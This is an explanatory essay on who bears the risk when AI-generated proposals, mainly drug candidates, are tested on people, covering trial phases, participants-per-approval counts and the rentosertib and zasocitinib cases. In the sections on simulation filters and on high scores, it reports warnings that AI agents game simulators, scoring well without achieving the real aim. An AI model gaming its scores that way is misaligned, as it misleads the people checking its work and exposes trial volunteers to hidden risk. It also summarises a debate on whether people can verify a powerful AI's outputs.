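# Who Bears the Risk When AI Proposals Are Tested on People

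## Checking an idea by trying it on people

A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and nobody is harmed if the proof is wrong. Lean, a language in which software confirms that each step of a proof follows from the steps before it, has made such checks very easy to run. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) credits tools of this sort with removing a critical bottleneck in theoretical computer science. Medicine has no comparable check. Chemists can describe a new molecule exactly and test it on cells and rats, but doctors find out what it does to patients only by giving it to patients.

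A human test checks a proposal by exposing people, or their money, to it and seeing what happens. Drug trials are the most familiar example. Others include following a new diet for a year, putting savings into an untried trading strategy, and driving an experimental vehicle on a public road. AI systems can now produce proposals of all these kinds at very little cost, which raises the separate questions of who risks being harmed when somebody tries one out and who bears the losses if harm occurs.

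People also check AI output in ways that put them at very little risk. Companies pay raters to compare chatbot answers, and programmers review code that AI systems write. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes having a second language model point out possible bugs, because a programmer can judge a suspected bug far more easily than find one. A reviewer who misjudges a bug loses some time, and any damage from the bug comes later, when others run the program. In a human test, the evidence is what happens to the person trying the proposal, so that person may learn it was bad by being injured.

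### Who takes part, and what they can lose

A tester is anyone whose body, money or safety is at stake in a human test, whether or not they agreed to it. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the test, pays for it and stands to gain from the result. The developer built the AI system that produced the proposal. It may be the same firm as the sponsor, or it may sell a general-purpose chatbot and never learn that a test took place. A bystander is a tester who did not agree to the test, such as a pedestrian who crosses in front of an experimental car. Later beneficiaries are the patients who take an approved drug years after the test, at a dose that earlier volunteers' side effects helped to set.

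Not every test has someone in each of these roles. For example, someone who changes their diet on a chatbot's advice is a tester without a sponsor, and nobody records the result.

The most obvious loss for people in a test is physical injury, followed by loss of money. They also lose time, which matters a good deal to a person with a fatal disease. Less visibly, a patient who receives a placebo or an experimental drug that does nothing may miss out on a drug that works. An injured volunteer has borne the risk, but the sponsor, an insurer, a public health service or the volunteer's own family may pay for their care.

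### The checks that come before people

Researchers normally put a proposal through cheaper checks before they expose anyone to it. Each check catches some bad proposals but misses others.

The cheapest way to check an idea is to search the literature, which can show that a question already has an answer but cannot answer a new one. Old patient records can reveal a little more, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that they show correlations, not causes. If patients on some drug lived longer, they may simply have been healthier to begin with.

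Next, simulation software can discard large numbers of molecules that are unlikely to bind to their target. But simulations are often crude approximations of physical processes, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that autonomous AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulator without achieving what it was supposed to measure. So the more heavily an AI system has searched for high scores in a simulation, the weaker the evidence from a good score. They recommend simulations as filters but reject them as replacements for experiments.

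Laboratory tests on cells and tissue show whether a substance does what the software predicted. Researchers can learn little from them about how a drug acts in a whole body, where the gut absorbs it, the liver breaks it down and what remains reaches other organs, so they study this in animals.

How well animal studies predict results in people is disputed. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 122 reviews covering 367 treatments. Among treatments whose first animal study was at least ten years old, 50 percent had reached some study in people and 5 percent had won regulatory approval. The paper also found 86 percent agreement between positive results in animals and in people. That figure compares the share of animal studies that were positive with the share of human studies that were positive, and it covers only treatments chosen for testing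 in people, so it does not give the odds that the next candidate will work. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a narrower review from September 2026, looked at rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries. Of 83 drug therapies that had gone on to human trials and whose outcomes the reviewers could classify, three had won approval as new drugs for the injury in question.

On safety, *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry database in which animal studies detected 48 percent of the harms that later appeared in people. When the animals showed no harm, people also showed none in 86 percent of cases. Several of the writers belong to groups that campaign against animal experiments, but they report this favourable figure too. An animal study that finds no harm therefore lowers the odds of injury but still leaves a real chance of it.

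### Trials, ethics review and consent

Before starting trials in the United States, a sponsor must send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal data, manufacturing details and study plan. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's public guide to clinical research, reviewers then have 30 days to let the trial proceed or put it on hold.

Phase 1 normally includes the first-in-human trial, in which a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, receive doses based on animal data so that researchers can learn how much the body tolerates. In Phase 2, researchers give the drug to up to several hundred patients with the disease and look for side effects and early signs of benefit, but the trials are too small to show that the drug works. Phase 3 trials are meant to show that, and they follow 300 to 3,000 patients for one to four years. They also supply most of the safety data, since smaller and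 shorter studies tend to miss rare or slow harms. The earliest testers therefore take their risk with the least information, while some harms are discovered only after many more people have taken the drug.

An ethics committee (called an institutional review board in the United States) must approve research on people before it starts. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of principles for such research, sets conditions for these committees. According to the American Medical Association's *Declaration of Helsinki Revision Process 2024* (2024), these conditions include enough independence to resist undue influence, at least one member of the public, and the authority to withdraw approval and suspend ongoing studies.

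Informed consent means that a person agrees to take part in a study after learning its purpose, risks and alternatives, and is free to refuse or leave. It depends on honest information, and the FDA can stop a trial that gives volunteers misleading materials. Consent alone does not settle how much risk a committee should let a volunteer accept.

Trials that assign patients to treatments at random must also meet a condition called equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Once experts know, some patients receive the worse treatment without anyone learning from it.

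### Avoidable and unavoidable tests

Sponsors and researchers have broken that condition on a large scale. *Assessment of redundant randomized clinical trials* (Jia, Liang and colleagues, 2023) examines 983 trials from mainland China that compared a routine treatment for a severe type of heart attack with a placebo or no treatment. In 775 of them, recruitment began or continued more than a year after clinical guidelines had made the treatment standard. All 775 concluded that the treatment was better, and the Chinese guideline of 2019 cited none of them. Jia and colleagues estimate that the 18,819 patients in the control groups suffered 3,305 additional cardiac events, including 1,091 deaths, because they went without proven care.

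The estimate is based on the trials' own reports, and in nearly all of those trials patients and staff probably knew who was getting the real treatment. That knowledge can bias a diagnosis of chest pain, though hardly a count of deaths. Only 121 of the 775 reports mentioned approval by an ethics committee.

These human tests were avoidable because the answer was already known or a filter could have supplied it. By contrast, a severe side effect of natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, could be found only by giving the drug to people. The drug worked in both animals and people, but, as Ineichen and colleagues note, the animal studies missed the side effect because the virus that causes it does not occur in rodents. A larger or longer rat study would have missed it too.

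Some tests could be avoided if more people could see earlier results. Companies keep many failed experiments to themselves, and Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI systems working only from public data may propose experiments that a private laboratory has already tried and rejected. If such an experiment is a trial, volunteers would take a risk to answer a question that a company has already answered.

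### Cheap proposals and slow checks

Many people now worry that AI will produce more ideas than anyone can test. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect the cost of one more hypothesis to approach zero while the cost of physical testing stays about the same. *Scaling Science* (2026) likewise describes laboratory testing as expensive and limited in throughput. Ryan Cory-Wright adds in *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery* that clinical trials cannot easily grow as fast as the number of AI-generated ideas.

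The effort of producing an idea used to filter out some bad ones. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues this for scientific papers. When a plausible paper took months of expert work, the labour kept many bad ones out. AI removes most of that labour but leaves the reader with about as much work as before. Readers also can't tell at the outset which hypotheses are true. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a 2026 survey, notes that the field falls back on asking people or language models whether an idea seems novel and plausible. Such judgements overrate AI-generated ideas. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study in which these ideas lost more of their apparent quality than human ideas did once researchers carried them out. Automated checking is also weak. According to *The Verification Bottleneck*, current AI detects 21 percent of the errors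 in manuscripts.

Most of this evidence concerns papers and code. In medicine, the slowness predates the present wave of AI. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing an approved drug has roughly doubled every nine years, despite large advances in computational design. AI can also strengthen the filters, for instance with models that screen out likely failures before any volunteer takes them. Most surplus proposals will presumably wait, since sponsors have limited budgets and patients are scarce. The danger to people grows if sponsors skip filters to shorten the queue, or if individuals try the proposals at home.

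Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is more hopeful and has speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replies that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which has an unusually good rat model. Its Phase 3 trials succeed 83.7 percent of the time, against about 58 percent across all diseases, but they still take three to five years because researchers have to wait for enough patients to break a bone. Her argument seems right for diseases whose outcomes take that long to appear. A one-year trial is easier to imagine where doctors trust an early marker in the blood.

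Teslo also argues that AI will not design much better drugs without more data from human bodies, and that this calls for more and faster early trials. If so, progress in AI would raise demand for testers in those trials, at least for a while.

### Whether checking is easier than generating

These forecasts reflect a more general disagreement about whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. Many researchers hold that it is. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the standard example of a sudoku, which is slow to solve and trivial to check. Its counterexample is a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to show does people good or not. Wei argues that AI learns a task more readily when its results are easier to check, and that it helps to have an agreed right answer, a check that takes seconds, many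 checks at once, little noise and a graded score. A drug trial lacks most of these. If Wei is right, an AI system's skill at mathematics or programming is a poor guide to the quality of its medical proposals.

The general rule that checking a solution is easier than finding one rests partly on the choice of examples. Computer scientists define the class of problems called NP by the fact that a correct solution is quick to check, so checking looks easy inside it. Elsewhere the order can reverse. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. Defenders of the rule reasonably reply that a customer who cannot tell whether a program will stop can send it back and ask for a plainer one, but a hospital cannot ask for a drug whose effect on the liver is plain from its formula.

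Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the pessimistic view much further. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argues that people could not check the most consequential outputs of an artificial general intelligence before using them. The system would be smarter than people in the relevant field, so they could not go through all the options it considers. They also could not tell from inspecting its outputs whether the effects would be good, because nobody fully understands the world in which those effects would occur. His main concern is what he calls a pivotal act, one drastic enough to remove the danger from other AI systems. If people cannot perform such an act today, a plan for it must draw on knowledge they lack, so they could not trace its results using what they know. He adds that a system whose plans people could fully foresee would be weaker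 than they are.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" because, he says, checking is much easier than generating in virtually every field of practical research and development. He bases this mostly on experience and doesn't give a worked argument. He also accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can learn a great deal from experiments before then. He expects AI systems to build up to large projects from smaller tasks with quicker feedback.

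Yudkowsky and Christiano are partly talking about different things. Yudkowsky means inspecting a proposal before it is used, while Christiano appeals to experience that includes building the thing and running it. In Christiano's sense, even a drug trial is easier than inventing the drug, because a trial can show that a drug works without anyone understanding why. But a trial checks the drug by giving it to people, who bear the risk. Medicine makes this tolerable by starting with a few dozen people, so that any unexpected harm is limited to them. That method supports Christiano wherever a proposal can begin with a small group. It doesn't help with an act that affects everyone at once, because the whole population would be bystanders.

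## How many people it takes to find one treatment that works

Only a few dozen people take a new drug in its first trial. But most new drugs fail between that trial and approval, so a fair count of the people it takes to find one successful treatment has to include those who took the drugs that failed. Older counts covered only approved drugs and came to roughly 1,700 to 2,300 patients per drug.

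### Counting the people in failed trials

Hutchinson, Carlisle and colleagues (2021), in *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics Preceding Approval*, included drugs that failed as well. They searched ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public register of trials, for cancer drugs whose first trial of effectiveness began between 2006 and 2010. They randomly selected 120 of the 210 drugs that qualified. They added up everyone who had joined a cancer trial of one of these drugs before its maker applied for approval or, if it did not apply, within eight years.

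The 1,335 trials included 158,810 patients in total. The FDA approved 13 of the 120 drugs within the eight years, which works out to about 12,217 patients per approval. Because there were only 13 approvals, the statistical margin is wide, from about 8,000 to 22,000 patients.

Of all these patients, 69.8 percent took part in trials of drugs that did not win approval in that time. The share is high because 107 drugs failed, even though the typical failed drug had 328 patients and the typical approved one had 3,776. Of the 12,217 patients per approval, about 3,700 tested the drug that succeeded and about 8,500 tested others that did not.

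Approval is also a fairly low bar. Hutchinson and colleagues rated the 13 drugs on an American Society of Clinical Oncology scale that weighs a drug's benefit against its side effects. Four had intermediate or substantial value, or one for every 39,703 patients. Because that estimate rests on only four drugs, its margin of error is very wide (19,391 to 177,991), and it is best read as roughly "tens of thousands."

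Both numbers are probably too low, because American law does not require companies to register phase 1 trials. Drugs that failed in phase 1 are therefore missing from the sample, along with the people who took them. Adding the known phase 1 trials of the 120 drugs raised the count only slightly, to 12,852.

The one comparable count outside cancer gave a similar figure. In *Quantifying Patient Investment in Novel Neurological Drug Development*, MacPherson, Gumnit and colleagues (2022) followed 108 neurological drugs for nine years. The trials enrolled 66,751 participants and five drugs won approval, which works out to 13,350 participants per approval.

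These are counts of people exposed, most of whom were probably not injured. Some were in control groups and received standard care. Others lost little more than the time spent on extra clinic visits. The counts measure how many people had to accept an uncertain outcome, but showing how that outcome looked to each of them would require a separate measure.

### The odds for a single patient

Jonathan Kimmelman, a bioethicist at McGill University who worked on both of these counts, has also studied the odds for each patient. Zhang, Fergusson and Kimmelman (2020) estimate in *Proportion of Patients in Phase I Oncology Trials Receiving Treatments That Are Ultimately Approved* that one in 83 patients in phase 1 cancer trials receives a treatment that is later approved for their cancer. They compare this with published estimates that 10 to 19 percent of phase 1 patients suffer a serious adverse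 event. A patient in such a trial is therefore roughly ten times as likely to be seriously harmed as to receive a treatment that will be approved.

The odds in phase 2 are much better. *Proportion of patients in phase 2 oncology trials receiving treatments that are ultimately approved* (Ouimet, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) covers 400 trials drawn at random from those that began between 2012 and 2015. Of the 25,002 patients in these trials, 4,045 (16.2 percent, or about one in six) received a treatment that the FDA approved within seven and a half years. One in eleven received a treatment that was approved and also offered substantial benefit. The total includes patients in control groups, who never count as recipients of a new treatment. Excluding them would raise the 16 percent to about 19. Kimmelman told The ASCO Post that the odds in phase 3 are "probably more like one in three", but this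 is a guess.

Ouimet and colleagues interpret the jump from one in 83 to one in six as a sign that phase 1 trials are good at screening out drugs that would have failed later. That is surely part of the explanation, but some of the jump also comes from how phase 1 trials are designed. They start with low doses and work upwards, so many of their patients receive too little of a drug that later succeeds. These patients don't count as matches, because the two studies required a match on dose as well as on drug and disease.

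The earliest patients take their risk mostly for the benefit of later patients. Kimmelman told Healio that the scientific value of a phase 1 trial, rather than the prospect of getting a drug that works, justifies its risk.

### A formula for participants per approval

The number of people needed per approved drug depends on how many take part in each phase and how often drugs pass it. Let n₁, n₂ and n₃ be the number of people who test one drug in each phase, and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the chance that a drug passes each phase. We assume that a drug that passes phase 3 is approved.

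It is easiest to work backwards. If 60 percent of drugs pass phase 3, then one approval takes 1/0.6 drugs entering phase 3, or about 1.67 on average. In general it takes 1/p₃ drugs, each tested on n₃ people, so phase 3 needs n₃/p₃ people. Getting that many drugs into phase 3 means starting 1/(p₂p₃) drugs in phase 2, with n₂ people each. And getting that many into phase 2 means starting 1/(p₁p₂p₃) drugs in phase 1, with n₁ people each. The sum is:

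**participants per approval = n₁/(p₁p₂p₃) + n₂/(p₂p₃) + n₃/p₃**

In a hypothetical case, trials enroll 30 people in phase 1, 150 in phase 2 and 1,000 in phase 3, with pass rates of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.6. A treatment's chance of approval is then 0.12 when it enters phase 1, 0.24 when it enters phase 2 and 0.6 when it enters phase 3. One approval therefore takes an average of 30/0.12 = 250 people in phase 1, 150/0.24 = 625 in phase 2 and 1,000/0.6 = 1,667 in phase 3. The total is about 2,542 people, about two thirds of them in phase 3.

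If the phase 1 pass rate, p₁, rises from 0.5 to 0.85, the total falls by only 4 percent, to about 2,439. If the phase 3 pass rate, p₃, rises from 0.6 to 0.8 instead, the total falls by 25 percent, to about 1,906. This is because p₁ appears only in the first term of the formula, which also has the fewest people per drug, while p₃ divides every term. A late failure exposes more people because the drug has already been tested on everyone in the earlier phases as well as on a thousand people in the last one.

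Real cancer drugs need several times as many people as the invented one. The 120 drugs that Hutchinson and colleagues studied went through an average of about 11 trials each, often for several different cancers, and only 11 percent of the drugs won approval. The formula counts a drug that a company drops for lack of money as a failure. That is right for counting people, but it doesn't show whether the drug worked.

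A lower number is not always better. Halving phase 3 to 500 people would cut the invented total to about 1,708, a larger reduction than any improvement in the drugs considered so far. But a trial of 500 people misses more of the rare harms. Patients who take the drug after approval would then discover them, so the risk would only move to people whom nobody counts as testers. Hutchinson and colleagues similarly worry that smaller numbers before approval may mean longer uncertainty or more patients in trials afterwards.

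### What AI has changed so far

The best-known pass rates for drugs discovered with AI come from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), and reviews published in 2026 still rely on them. Jayatunga and colleagues found that molecules from companies founded around AI passed phase 1 in 80 to 90 percent of cases and phase 2 in about 40 percent. They called the phase 1 rate well above the industry's historical average and the phase 2 rate comparable to it.

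The percentages rest on very few drugs. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine in Chronic Kidney Disease*, a review, reports that 21 of 24 compounds had passed phase 1 and 4 of 10 had passed phase 2. Four out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent, so the true rate could be above or below the 29 percent industry average for phase 2 that BioSpace cites from the data firm PitchBook. With only ten drugs, the difference between 40 and 29 percent is about one success.

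The analysis also came from Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy that advises drug companies, and Meier, Markey and van Langen present it on the firm's website. That doesn't make it wrong, but *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 paper, points out that many outcomes came from the AI companies' own disclosures and not from independent registers. The paper also notes that firms use the label "AI-discovered" for anything from a little help with finding a molecule to a whole discovery programme.

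The newest count uses a more careful definition of an AI programme, and its results are a little less favourable. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes a comparison between small drug companies' programmes that verifiably used AI and programmes without it at companies of the same kind and size. Over the latest three years, 75 percent of the AI programmes passed phase 1, which Roland calls a substantial advantage. In phase 2 they did about as well as the others, and too few had finished phase 3 to draw a conclusion. The group is again small, and success rates across the whole industry had not changed. IQVIA isn't disinterested either, since it sells services to drug companies.

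Evidence from later trials is still thin, even in a wider count of drugs. *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, a 2026 conference abstract by Haque and Sai-Palm, identified 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. According to IntuitionLabs, an AI consultancy that reported the results, 60 of them had completed phase 1 and only 8 had completed phase 2. A drug can complete a phase without passing it, so these figures cannot be used as pass rates in the formula.

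So far, AI seems to have improved p₁ and left p₂ roughly where it was. The usual explanation is that the two phases test different things. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies absorb and clear it, and AI is good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen target helps against the disease, so even a perfectly designed molecule fails if the target turns out not to matter.

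The phase 1 results may be due partly to companies choosing easier problems, in which case AI deserves less of the credit. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, another 2026 review, reports an argument by Bender and colleagues that most AI programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. Roland's description gives this some support, since most of the programmes he counts used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target. A fair test would compare AI and non-AI drugs aimed at the same targets, and none of these counts does that.

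Even if AI deserves all the credit, it only slightly reduces the number of people needed. With p₁ at 0.75, IQVIA's figure, the invented example needs about 2,458 people per approval instead of 2,542. But the formula leaves out one benefit. Drugs often fail phase 1 because volunteers cannot tolerate them, so a higher pass rate probably means fewer volunteers are made ill.

The steady phase 2 pass rate in Roland's results is evidence that AI isn't only helping weak drugs get through phase 1, at least among the small companies in the sample. If it were, p₁ might rise to 0.85, but the extra drugs would all fail in phase 2 and p₂ would drop to about 0.235. The number of approvals would stay the same, while people per approval would rise from 2,542 to about 2,979, because more patients would be testing drugs that had no chance of approval.

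### More candidates, weaker candidates and better filters

Participants per approval is a ratio, and it can fall while the total number of people exposed goes up. In the invented example, a sponsor that starts 100 drugs in phase 1 will expose 30,500 people by the end and win 12 approvals. Changing the number of drugs, or their quality, gives quite different results:

| Case | Drugs entering phase 1 | People exposed | Approvals | People per approval |
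|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 30,500 | 12 | 2,542 |
| Twice as many drugs, equally good | 200 | 61,000 | 24 | 2,542 |
| Twice as many drugs, but p₂ falls to 0.2 | 200 | 41,000 | 12 | 3,417 |
| Better filter raises p₂ to 0.6, same number started | 100 | 40,500 | 18 | 2,250 |
| Better filter raises p₂ to 0.6, fewer started | 67 | about 27,000 | 12 | 2,250 |

If AI only doubles the number of candidates and their quality stays the same, twice as many people are exposed and twice as many drugs come out, so the number of people exposed per drug does not change. Whether the extra testing is good depends on how much the extra drugs are worth and whether the extra volunteers joined freely, but it is at least not wasteful.

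In the third row, where candidates are weaker, 10,500 more people take part than at the starting point, and patients get no additional drugs. This could happen if companies came to see ideas as costing almost nothing and used trials to sort them. The main deterrent for now is the price of a trial, which the sponsor pays. That protects testers only where the sponsor's costs rise with the testers' risks, and a small phase 1 trial can be cheap to run but dangerous to join.

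In this example, better filters always lower the number of trial participants per approval, but they lower the total only if sponsors then start fewer drugs, as in the last row. Sponsors have good reason to start as many drugs as before, or more, because each one is more likely to succeed and is therefore a better investment. More people may then take part in trials than before the filter improved. Those trials would be more likely to lead to an approved treatment, which is still a gain for participants and later patients, but better AI won't necessarily reduce the number of human tests.

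Some evidence from before the current wave of AI suggests how much filters could reduce the number of patients needed to find a treatment that works. Hutchinson and colleagues compared cancer drugs whose early trials had selected patients by a biological marker of the drug's target with cancer drugs whose early trials had not. Drugs in the first group took 8,421 patients per approval, and those in the second took 15,470. The margins of error overlap widely, and the researchers describe such comparisons as exploratory. The count for the first group also excludes the many people who were screened for the marker and turned away.

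A stricter filter also harms patients, because it will reject some drugs that would have worked, and the patients who needed them will never find out. Nobody tests the rejected drugs on people, so this error leaves hardly any trace, but a drug that fails in phase 3 makes the news. Companies and regulators could easily come to care only about the visible mistake.

### Why the highest scores mislead

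An AI system that designs drugs usually proposes far more molecules than anyone could test, scores them with a filter, and selects the highest-scoring ones. Each score reflects both the molecule's real quality and the filter's error. A molecule can rank near the top because it is excellent, or because it is good and the filter overrated it. Excellent molecules are rare, so the second case is common, and the real quality of the top molecules is on average lower than their scores.

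If the quality of molecules and the error in their scores are unrelated and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit, then on average half of a score's distance above the mean is error. The top-scoring molecule of 100 will score about 3.5 units above the mean but be only about 1.8 units better than average, while the top scorer of 10,000 will score about 5.4 and be about 2.7 better. The larger search finds a better molecule, which is a fair argument for searching widely, but it also raises the overestimate from about 1.8 units to 2.7. A sponsor that trusts the score may skip an animal study it would otherwise have run.

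The problem is more serious when a filter makes rare but very large errors, because a larger search then selects worse candidates. Suppose a gap in a simulator's physics gives one molecule in 1,000 an absurdly high score. A chemist who tries 20 molecules will almost certainly not include one of these. An AI system that tries 10,000 will find about ten, and they will fill the top places in its ranking. Tomašev and colleagues warn about AI agents that score well in simulators without achieving the real aim. That case is even harder, because the system steers towards the gap instead of finding it by chance.

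Candidates picked by one filter tend to share the flaws it misses. If the filter cannot detect a certain kind of liver damage, several drugs in the same batch may cause it, exposing volunteers in several trials to the same hidden risk at the same time. A second filter helps if it makes different kinds of errors. For example, there is no particular reason to expect a molecule that scores well because of a gap in a simulator to do well in tests on liver cells. A second simulator built on the same data would help much less, even if its scores agreed with the first one's.

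This kind of selection also happens within the trials. Phase 2 trials are small, and some drugs pass them by luck. Those drugs then enter phase 3, which serves partly to identify such flukes. In the invented example, that takes a thousand people per drug.

### Failures that nobody publishes

Sponsors could avoid some of these errors if they knew what had already failed. American rules have improved disclosure for drugs that succeed. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* compares 142 trials behind 37 approved neuropsychiatric drugs, some from before a 2007 disclosure law and some from after it. Of the 101 earlier trials, sponsors had registered 64 percent and posted results on the register for 10 percent, although 90 percent had appeared in journals. For the 41 later trials, all three figures were 100 percent.

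That is a large change, but the study includes only drugs that reached the market. It cannot show what happens to the trials of abandoned drugs, which are the trials other companies most need to hear about. Phase 1 trials don't have to be registered, so a drug may harm its first volunteers and be abandoned without any public record.

In the invented example, suppose a target in the body looks promising but plays no part in the disease. A company that pursues it will, on average, test two drugs on a total of 60 people in phase 1 to get one into phase 2, where a trial in 150 patients will show that it doesn't work. If the company doesn't disclose this and three others try the same target, another 630 people will take part in trials of a question the first company has already answered. These trials are avoidable, but neither the volunteers nor the ethics committees can know that. The consent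 form will describe the question as open, and the doctors who wrote it will believe that it is.

Repeating a failed trial can be worthwhile. The first company's molecule may have failed because too little of it reached the target, and a better molecule might work. But the second company needs the first one's data to tell whether the problem was the molecule or the target. The first company has little reason to share its data, since that would save a competitor money, and the volunteers who could be spared a second trial have no say in whether it does.

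AI could lead companies to repeat each other's failed trials more often. Many companies now train models on the same published papers, so their systems are likely to arrive at similar targets at about the same time. A model trained mostly on successes will also overrate candidates that failed in unpublished trials, and a search for high scores will then select them. Companies could reduce this without publishing everything by pooling data from their failed trials to train the models that filter candidates, while keeping the details confidential. This would help protect later volunteers from being given treatments that had already failed in others.

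## AI-designed drugs in human trials

Before a new drug reaches people, its makers choose a target, the part of the body the drug will act on (usually a protein), and a molecule that acts on it. AI can help with either choice or both, and companies call the drug "AI-designed" in every case. The difference matters to trial volunteers. If patients already take another drug that blocks the same target, doctors know roughly what blocking it does to the body. If the target is new, doctors first learn this from the effects on the volunteers.

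Insilico Medicine, a company listed in Hong Kong, used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a pill for a fatal lung disease. Generate Biomedicines started from a known asthma target, a protein called TSLP, and used AI to improve an antibody against it. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, that antibody is now in two phase 3 trials of 786 people each.

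### Zasocitinib and the dispute over the label

The drug closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that the Japanese company Takeda bought from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion. In two large trials, 69 to 71 percent of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on placebo. Takeda also tested it against deucravacitinib, an approved pill from Bristol Myers Squibb. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at week 16, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib.

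It is unclear whether zasocitinib, a compound that dates from 2020, was designed by AI. pharmaphorum's *Insilico ends 2025 with $293m Hong Kong IPO* calls it "AI-designed", but Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds by combining machine learning with software that simulates the physical forces between a molecule and a protein. The drug's target, an immune-system enzyme called TYK2, was not new either, since deucravacitinib also blocks it. Peter Tummino, who runs research at Nimbus, told the trade publication PharmaVoice that he would not call zasocitinib the "first AI-approved drug".

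Tummino's caution seems right. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists improve on an existing kind of drug, but weak evidence that AI can find treatments nobody had thought of. Anyone who counts zasocitinib as a success for AI should also count the deaths linked to SGR-2921, a cancer drug from Schrödinger, another company that relies on physics-based software. Schrödinger stopped the drug in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in a phase 1 trial, and IntuitionLabs lists it among the failures of AI drug discovery.

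### How many there are

The dispute over the label makes the drugs hard to count. The 117 "AI-enabled" drugs that Haque and Sai-Palm identified came from 63 companies. Both researchers declared no financial relationships, whereas many of the field's figures come from consultancies and AI companies. Medspark, an industry tracker that IntuitionLabs cites, put the number of "AI-designed" programmes above 173 in early 2026, a larger total even though its label sounds narrower. Neither the FDA's approval records nor ClinicalTrials.gov shows whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so nobody can settle the count from official records.

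As of 18 November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The FDA is expected to decide on zasocitinib in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), and European regulators are also reviewing it.

### How rentosertib reached patients

Rentosertib is a better test of AI than zasocitinib, because both its target and its molecule came from AI systems. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs until the patient can no longer breathe properly. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis. The two usual drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the decline but do not reverse it.

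In its announcement of the phase 3 trial, Insilico Medicine (2026) says it found the target with software that combined data from scarred tissue with biological networks, scientific papers, patents and a score for relevance to ageing. The software ranked an enzyme called TNIK first among the proteins of one large family. A second AI system then generated molecules to fit TNIK. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers first worked out the structure of part of the enzyme, and the software then produced molecules that could bond to that part and fill a deep pocket beside it.

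Going from choosing the target to naming a drug candidate took about 18 months. After animal studies, Insilico ran a phase 1 trial with 78 healthy participants, some of whom took a placebo. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes that trial and a separate phase 1 trial in China. Cancer researchers had studied TNIK for years, but no drug aimed at it had reached human trials, so the healthy volunteers in both studies were testing both a new molecule and a new target.

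### What the phase 2a trial found

Insilico then tested rentosertib on 71 patients at 22 sites in China, and Xu and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025. The researchers randomly assigned patients to four groups: 30 milligrams once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day, 60 milligrams once a day, or placebo. Each drug group had 18 patients, and the placebo group had 17. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. Patients could continue their usual medicines, and about half were taking nintedanib or pirfenidone.

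The result that made the news was the change in lung capacity, measured as the amount of air a person can force out after a deep breath. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that capacity rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients taking 60 milligrams once a day (95 percent confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9) and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on placebo (−116.1 to 75.6). Patients with this disease rarely improve, so any gain is striking. The average gain on the drug also exceeds the roughly 80 millilitres that *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI* gives as the smallest change that matters to patients.

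But the intervals are very wide. Patients on the top dose did better than those on placebo by about 119 millilitres, and a rough calculation from the two published intervals gives a range for the true difference of about −10 to 250 millilitres, which just includes no effect. Some measurements were also unreliable. In two patients, one of them on placebo, lung capacity differed by more than 600 millilitres between the first screening and the start of treatment. An error of that size in one patient would move the average of a group of 17 by about 35 millilitres, which is more than the average decline on placebo.

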